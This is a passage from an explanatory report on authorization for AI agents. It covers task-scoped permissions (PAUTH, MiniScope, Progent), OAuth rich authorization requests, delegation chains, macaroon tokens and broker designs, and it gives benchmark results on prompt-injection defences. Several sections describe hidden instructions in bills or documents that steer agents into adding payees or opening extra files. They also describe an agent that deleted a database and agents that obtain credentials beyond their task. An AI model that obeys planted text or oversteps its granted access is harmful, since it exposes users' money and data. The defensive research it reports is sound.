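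The researchers tested MiniScope on model-written requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They also told other models to select the fewest permissions for these requests. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope's choices 70–83% of the time, and two open models matched them 20–34% of the time. MiniScope added little delay. For tasks across several applications, it raised the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, compared with 20.50 seconds when GPT-5 chose the permissions.

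The paper also reports that six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, advertised only reading emails, which required 32 methods. Its permissions covered 50 methods, including ones that change and delete emails.

These tests measured how narrow the permissions were, how long the process took and how often users had to confirm something. They didn't measure how many attacks MiniScope stopped or how many tasks agents completed. For the electricity bill, MiniScope would request the transfer scope and leave out unrelated ones, but the agent could still pay any amount to anyone. Zhu and colleagues left out limits on payees and amounts because having to approve them could overwhelm users. MiniScope also can't select a scope that doesn't exist, so it couldn't have given PocketOS a token just for domains.

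### Progent checks each call

*Progent*, which Shi, He and colleagues first published in April 2025 and have since revised, describes a system that does limit payees and amounts. Progent sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call against a policy, so the bank doesn't have to change anything. For the electricity bill, it could work like this.

1. A model reads the user's request and writes the first policy. The agent may read the bill and transfer money from the current account to the electricity company, and Progent blocks everything else.
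2. The agent reads the bill, and the model proposes limiting the transfer to £84.
3. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, looks for any call that the new policy allows and the old one didn't. It finds none, so Progent applies the new policy automatically.
4. If hidden text in the bill persuades the model to add another payee, the solver detects the extra permission. Progent then waits for approval.

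Progent applies a new policy automatically only if the current policy already allows every call that the new one allows. Hidden text can't make the solver approve a broader policy, but it can still influence values that the first policy left open. The first policy allowed any amount, so a false bill for £840 could lead the model to narrow the allowed amount to £840.

Sharma and colleagues classify Progent as access control because they describe its policies as written in advance. That description doesn't fit the revised version, which writes a policy for each task. More importantly, Progent differs from PAUTH in who does the checking. With Progent, the bank still issues a token for transfers in general, so a thief who copies the token can use it without going through Progent. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, it also can't check tools built into the agent. This could be a serious gap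 for coding agents, since PocketOS's agent deleted the database through a terminal command.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. To represent a careless user, they automatically approved every request for more permission. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. When a person carefully reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that with Progent, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell slightly without an attack, from 79.4% to 76.3%, but rose from 54.0% to 61.3% during attacks.

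Later tests were mixed. All three of the following come from papers that present a competing system.

- *Agent-Sentry* (2026) found that Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks on the paper's own benchmark but completed only 69.2% of the tasks. On a different set, it completed 93.7% and blocked 88.4%, taking 4.26 seconds per run.
- In *SecureClaw* (2026), 24 of 629 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against Progent, and it completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw also completed 59, so the low figure may be due to the model or the tasks.
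- *Bounded Agents* (2026) used policies written by hand and saw no successful attacks.

AgentDojo is also becoming too easy as a test of resistance to attacks. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models without any extra protection resisted all 20 attempts at a standard attack in AgentDojo's banking tasks. Progent's large improvement with GPT-4o may therefore overstate how much it would add now, at least against that attack. In the same tests, a fixed list of approved payees reduced the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Such a list could also block someone's first payment to a new electricity supplier.

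### What OAuth can already carry

Since May 2023, OAuth has had a way to request permission for one specific payment. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), published as RFC 9396, added a field called authorization_details for structured information that a scope can't express. The example in the RFC is a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant.

To pay the electricity bill, the agent would read it and then ask the bank for permission to pay the company £84 from the current account. The bank would show the user these details and issue a token for that payment. This would protect the user about as well as PAUTH, and the user would approve something once in either case.

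PAUTH has a clearer advantage for longer tasks. Sharma and colleagues object that Rich Authorization Requests need every value at approval, so a task with several steps may need several approvals. In their tests, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls, and 26 needed at least five.

The standard is already useful for simpler jobs. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by product manager Vivek Vuppala, describes an employee who asks an agent to get them access to a dashboard. The agent gets permission to submit one request for that dashboard, and the permission expires if unused. A different dashboard or level of access needs fresh confirmation. Vuppala stresses that the standard only carries these details and that the receiving system has to enforce them.

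Nobody seems to have published a count of how many services accept such requests, but support seems patchy. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, explains that the standard doesn't give services a way to describe the details they accept, so developers have to arrange this separately. That may suit a bank and an accounting program that work together for years, but not an agent using a service for the first time. Zehavi, who works at Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes letting programs look up the required format.

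Software for building agents often doesn't check individual calls either. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. By default, all three limit which tools an agent has but don't check whether each call is authorized with the particular values it uses.

### Tasks whose steps emerge later

One objection to task-scoped authorization is that the agent often doesn't know at the start what it will need. PAUTH can handle an unknown payment amount because the slice can refer to the amount on the bill. It is little help with a request like "Sort out my electricity", which might mean paying a bill, disputing it or changing supplier. Progent can add permissions as the agent learns more, but an attacker's instructions may produce a similar request for more permissions.

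Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first. The agent could read the account and recent bills, choose a plan, and then ask for any further permission it needs. This is a sensible compromise when reading is fairly harmless, but less so when the agent can also send information elsewhere.

An agent's plan can also require more access than the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. MiniScope would find the smallest set of permissions for such a plan, but that set would still be broader than the task required. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend that agents compare several adequate plans and look for one that fits their existing permissions before asking for more.

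### When the model misreads the request

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises two objections to PAUTH. The request may be ambiguous, and someone may manipulate it so that the slice covers more than the user intended. For example, a user might paste text from a web page into the request without noticing that the text contains an instruction.

Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem, which an agent can reduce by restating the task for the user to confirm. They also argue that most translation errors would be safe. If the bank's model got the payee wrong, the agent's correct payment wouldn't match, and the bank would ask the user. An error would let a harmful payment through only if it matched the details of that payment, which is very unlikely by chance.

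This is convincing for random errors, but the agent and the bank may use similar models that make the same mistake. Both might take "this month's bill" to mean the one issued this month, when the user meant the one due this month. The agent would then request exactly the payment the bank expected, and nobody would ask the user. Progent has a similar weakness because its solver compares each change with an initial policy that was also written by a model.

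### How often users have to decide

Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use by different kinds of user. MiniScope needed confirmation for 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was, or about 4 to 12 prompts a day for someone who made 20 requests. For a simulated user that weighed each decision, MiniScope produced about a quarter as many prompts as a system that prompted for every method separately.

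Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval. This isn't directly comparable with per-task figures, because one task can involve several updates and another none. PAUTH did not prompt the user further when a task was fully specified, but it relies on the user reading each request carefully before signing it, including any details the agent has added.

Fewer prompts should help, but none of these figures measures whether real people read them. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting one approval cover several related calls, as long as the calls stay within the approval's limits. In the electricity example, the user's approval of the payment could also cover downloading the receipt.

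### Which services take part

MiniScope and Progent can work with existing services unchanged, whereas PAUTH needs each service to check the agent's calls. Sharma and colleagues suggest that sensitive services, such as banks, adopt PAUTH directly. For other services, a company could run a trusted proxy that checks each call against the task and then contacts the service with an ordinary OAuth token.

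The proxy makes adoption easier, but it holds a token with broad permissions, so the protection depends on the proxy working correctly. Zhou and Zhang illustrate the more general problem with email. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly but then issues a credential that allows any email. If the agent writes to Bob, the mail service accepts the credential and sends the message. Either the credential has to include the original limits, or something else has to enforce them before the request reaches the mail service.

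### What the tests leave out

In their November 2026 survey, Zhou and Zhang argue that tests should also measure what an agent could have done. An agent with permission to empty an account may still pay the electricity bill correctly, and an ordinary test would count this as a success. They also want tests to cover approvals that users withdraw during a task, several requests at once and the number of times the agent interrupts the user. *Authorization Architectures* adds delay, legitimate calls that a system blocks and the quality of the records left for auditors.

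Failures partway through a task also need testing. Suppose the agent asks the bank to pay £84 and the connection times out before the bank answers. The bank may have made the payment. If the user withdraws permission, the agent can't try again, but the original request isn't cancelled. If the user leaves the permission in place and the agent tries again, it may pay the bill twice.

Conventional programs often solve this by giving both attempts the same identifier, so the service can recognise the duplicate. In Vuppala's dashboard example, a repeated request returns the original tracking number. Zhou and Zhang point out that this is less reliable with an agent, which may change its plan after a timeout. It might pay by card instead, or split the payment in two, and the bank would then have no matching identifier.

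## Passing authority from one agent to another: tests of delegation chains

PAUTH, MiniScope and Progent limit what one agent can do, but agents often share a job. A manager agent may delegate part of its work to a second agent, which may delegate part of that to a third. An ordinary OAuth grant covers only the step from the user to the first agent. Delegation between agents therefore violates the fifth SaaS assumption, that authority passes once, from a user to one program.

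### Three agents and one folder

Suppose an employee wants a briefing on a project whose folder holds 200 documents. At 09:00, the employee gives a manager agent read access to the folder for a day. At 10:00, the manager agent asks a research agent to summarise one document, the project plan, within an hour. The research agent sends its summary to a formatting agent, which only has to lay out the text.

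The easiest way to build this is to copy the manager agent's access token to the other two agents. If the token lasts all day, the agents have the following access.

| Agent | Access it needs | Access with a copied token |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 200 documents until 09:00 tomorrow | The same |
| Research | One document until 11:00 today | 200 documents until 09:00 tomorrow |
| Formatting | The summary only | 200 documents until 09:00 tomorrow |

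If a hidden instruction in the project plan ends up in the summary, the formatting agent could follow it and open any document in the folder. The file service would accept the request because the token is valid, and would log it under the manager agent's name. The employee could cancel the token, but this would stop all three agents.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) advises against forwarding tokens in this way and recommends token exchange, in which the authorization server issues a new token for the next step.

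### What token exchange records

With token exchange, the research agent could get a token for one document and one hour. The token would name the employee as the user, the research agent as the program now acting, and the manager agent as one that acted earlier. This is much better than a copy, but the file service can't use the token to check whether the server narrowed the access. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, points out that under the standard, the names of earlier agents are for information only, and services must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request.

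The record is also weak evidence after something goes wrong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that the record lists the agents but not the limits that applied at each step, and that only the authorization server writes it. If the research agent read the wrong document, an investigator could see that the server had issued a token, but couldn't prove which document the manager agent had asked for.

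Liu and colleagues propose a signed record of each handover and its limits. The server signs every record, and the agent handing over the work may also sign, so that neither could later invent or deny the handover alone. If the agent doesn't sign, an investigator must rely on the server's record alone. They also add a way to pause and ask the user, for example when an agent first delegates to an unfamiliar one.

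Recording the limits doesn't guarantee that a service can compare them. Otsuka and colleagues observe that services have no shared vocabulary for scopes. A program therefore can't determine whether one supplier's "view projects" is narrower than another's "read files".

### Tokens that holders can only narrow

Macaroons (2014) and the newer Biscuit format let any holder of a token add restrictions to it without contacting the authorization server, but never remove them.

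A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can practically produce the right code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

1. The file service has a secret key, *K*. It issues a macaroon for reading the folder until 09:00 tomorrow and calculates a signature, *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, those terms).
2. The manager agent adds a restriction, "only the project plan, before 11:00". It calculates *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, the restriction) and gives the research agent the terms, the restriction and *s*₁, but not *s*₀.
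3. The research agent asks for the project plan. The file service starts from *K*, recalculates both signatures and checks that the last one matches. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

The research agent can't remove the restriction without *s*₀, which it can't work out from *s*₁. Adding a looser restriction, such as "before Friday", would have no effect because the earlier ones still apply. The formatting agent gets the summary but no token.

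Any service that checks a macaroon needs *K*, so it could also issue macaroons. This drawback is acceptable when one file service holds *K* but risky when ten suppliers do. Biscuit uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token without being able to create one. Asor objects that Biscuit uses its own data format and rule language, whereas OAuth software already has others.

Narrowing a token also leaves the original intact. The manager agent can still read all 200 documents, and so can anyone who steals its token. The manager could start 200 research agents and give each a narrow token for a different document, which together would cover the whole folder. Asor's own format limits how long a chain can be but not how many agents one agent can delegate to.

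### Testing the chain against hijacked agents

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines whether an agent could exceed the authority it received if an attacker controlled everything its model writes. The paper considers four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent tricked into using more permission than its task needs, and a compromised sub-agent with overly broad access. It derives eight requirements for a secure system from these threats.

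The first system was a simple one that copied one broad token to every agent and let the model decide which actions to allow. All four attacks succeeded, which was almost inevitable because the system had none of the eight protections.

For the more useful comparison, Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP authorization specification. The first three, which are frameworks for building agents, met none of the requirements by default. None is presented as controlling authorization, so this result is mainly a warning to developers who assume that they do.

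MCP did better because each token works with only one server, which gives some protection against theft. Dantuluri and Sundi still rated it vulnerable to the other three threats. They also rated it twice against the eight requirements, once alongside the frameworks and once alongside eight other standards and token formats.

| Requirement | MCP's defaults | What MCP can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person | Partial | Partial |
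| Only narrow access at each step | No | No |
| Tie each token to its holder | Partial | Partial |
| Issue short-lived tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | Partial | No |
| Pass on revocations promptly | Partial | No |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | No | Partial |
| Decide outside the model | Partial | Partial |

The ratings for replacing keys and passing on revocations can't both be right, since MCP can't provide by default something it can't provide at all. The "yes" for short-lived tokens is also generous, because the specification only recommends them. Dantuluri and Sundi describe these ratings as their own reading and invite others to check them. Their broader finding, that none of the nine standards and formats meets all eight requirements, doesn't depend on the disputed entries.

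To fill the gap, they wrote a broker program of about 160 lines that handles every handover and tool call. In the three-agent example, the manager agent would request a token from the broker that gave access only to the project plan, for one hour. The broker would tie this token to the research agent's cryptographic identity so that no other program could use it. When the research agent called the file tool, the broker would check the token, its limits and the agent's identity, then log the whole chain.

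The broker stopped all four attacks, as well as 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a limit or using a token derived from a revoked one. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. A random forgery would almost certainly fail anyway, so this test is mainly a check for programming errors.

Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 with a copied token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. Those figures depend on the size of the simulated environment and tasks. More generally, adding another thousand tools would give the sub-agent a thousand more actions with a copied token and none with the broker.

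Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. Checks by a broker elsewhere on a network would take longer, but the delay should still be small compared with a model's response time.

Narrowing access only partly solves the confused deputy problem. The broker can stop the research agent from opening a second document, but it can't stop the agent from following an instruction in the project plan to leave the budget overrun out of the summary, because reading and summarising the plan are the agent's job. A hijacked manager agent can also request a token for any of the 200 documents. Narrowing limits the harm that agents further down the chain can do, but the manager agent still decides what to pass on.

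Honest mistakes can also pass down the chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that agents tend to carry out any request that breaks no clear rule. If the manager agent misunderstands the employee, the research and formatting agents may each do their part correctly and still produce the wrong briefing. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person. This would help, but it would also bring back some of the interruptions that delegation avoids.

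One attack on the broker did succeed, as expected. An attacker who could present the victim's identity as well as the stolen token could use that token, so the protection depends on keeping the identity keys safe. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet added the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model, so it's unclear how often a real manager agent would ask for the right document, or how many jobs would stop because it had asked for too little. They also haven't released the broker's code, and they work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

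### Revoking access in another company

Because every call goes through the broker, the broker can revoke the manager agent's token and refuse any token derived from it. This is harder when the file service belongs to another company and checks tokens itself. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that the service shouldn't have to contact the employee's company on every call. That would be slow, would fail whenever the company's server was down, and would reveal to the company each time its agent used the service.

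Asor proposes sending the service the whole chain of tokens. Each token contains a hash of the one before it, so an attacker can't attach a narrow token to a different, broader one. The service checks that no token allows more or lasts longer than the one before it, that the agent holds the right key, and that none of the tokens is on a downloaded revocation list.

That list can be out of date. Suppose the file service downloads it at 10:15 and every 15 minutes after that. If the employee revokes the manager agent's access at 10:20, the research agent could keep reading the project plan until 10:30. Asor recommends giving agents at the end of a chain tokens that last seconds or minutes, which would shorten the delay.

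*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) instead keeps the delegations in a central graph that a service consults for each request. A change can then take effect at the next request, and the service can check conditions such as "only inside the company network" at that moment. But every service has to be able to reach the graph, a dependence that Reece wants to avoid.

Reece also wants the service to check both the authority the agent received through the chain and the permissions of the person the agent acts for. But a chain can't control access that an agent gets some other way. PocketOS's agent would have bypassed a chain by using the token it found in a file.

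Many services don't authenticate callers, let alone check a delegation chain. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. The researchers in that study tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### Resources that an agent obtains during the work

An agent can also gain authority by creating something new, such as an account, a rented server or a link that lets others open a document. A sharing link can keep working after the token used to create it expires. For much the same reason, Railway doesn't let programs with an OAuth grant create project tokens.

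*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task in which an agent may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computing environment. The agent orders it from the right provider at the right price, and the provider delivers. But the environment comes with an administrator's credential and can affect outside systems. Every check on the purchase passes, although the agent now has far more access than the task allowed.

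A spending limit does not cover other cases. An agent allowed only one helper could sign up for four free ones under different names. It could also return a purchase for a refund but keep a working credential.

Zhu and Wang would therefore approve the resource separately from the purchase.

1. The agent proposes the purchase. If the task allows it, the system reserves the money and places the order.
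2. The provider returns the new credential to a vault that the agent can't read.
3. A program checks with the provider what the credential can actually do. If it can't establish a safe upper limit, the credential stays in the vault.
4. The system compares these permissions with the task's limits, taking into account everything else the agent has acquired. A rule might allow an agent to read sensitive data or publish to outsiders, but not both.
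5. If the credential passes, the agent gets a reference that works only through a broker, which checks the permission again at each use.

In the $20 example, the administrator's credential would stay in the vault. Cloud providers already make some similar distinctions. Zhu and Wang note that AWS separates permission to start a server from permission to give that server a particular role. Their method would extend the same idea to accounts, credentials and other agents, whoever provides them.

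One test applied the rules to 60 prepared sequences of events across five kinds of resource. The system accepted all 20 safe sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test, which used Docker, a tool for running programs in isolated containers, both safe cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorised container. Parts of the Codex and Gemini software also completed all 54 test calls, but these were fixed calls on one machine, with no model choosing what to do.

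Zhu and Wang also proved eight safety properties. One is that a refund can't restore an agent's capacity to acquire more resources while the old resource still works. The proofs assume that every new resource and every later use passes through the broker, and that the provider supplies reliable information about permissions. A company could meet these conditions with a few cloud suppliers, but it would be much harder to meet them for an agent that signs up for unfamiliar websites, since many of them have no reliable way to report what a new account can do.

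### What the standards bodies have agreed

Token exchange has been a standard since 2020, but longer delegation chains still have no agreed format. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no production-ready standard let every service trace a chain back to a person. In August, Reece found no widely deployed way to check a chain across companies without contacting the company where it began.

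At a June meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force's OAuth group, one participant had counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months and called the number overwhelming, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). Several of the drafts cover the same ground. Asor's makes each service check the narrowing, Liu and colleagues' adds signed records, and *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles for recording the agents in a chain. Asor says the intention is to converge with some of the other drafts. Until then, two companies that adopt different designs could be unable to read each other's chains, even if both designs are sound.

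The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has advanced further. By September, the IETF's workload identity group had adopted it as a basis for its own work, though that doesn't make it a standard. The draft mostly combines existing standards and says that the language model must never have access to credentials. It leaves open how to translate a task into the permissions it requires, which is the problem that PAUTH and Progent address. Charter text on the mailing list of the IETF's OAuth group also includes new mechanisms for agents that work across several organisations.

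The US standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, consists mostly of questions, including whether an agent's identity should last only for a task and how to revoke its keys. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that NIST received over 600 formal responses and was planning a project to demonstrate possible answers. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, this project will cover the link between users and agents but focus on agents inside a single organisation. It would therefore cover the three agents preparing a briefing if one company ran both them and the file service, but probably not a chain that continued into a supplier's systems.
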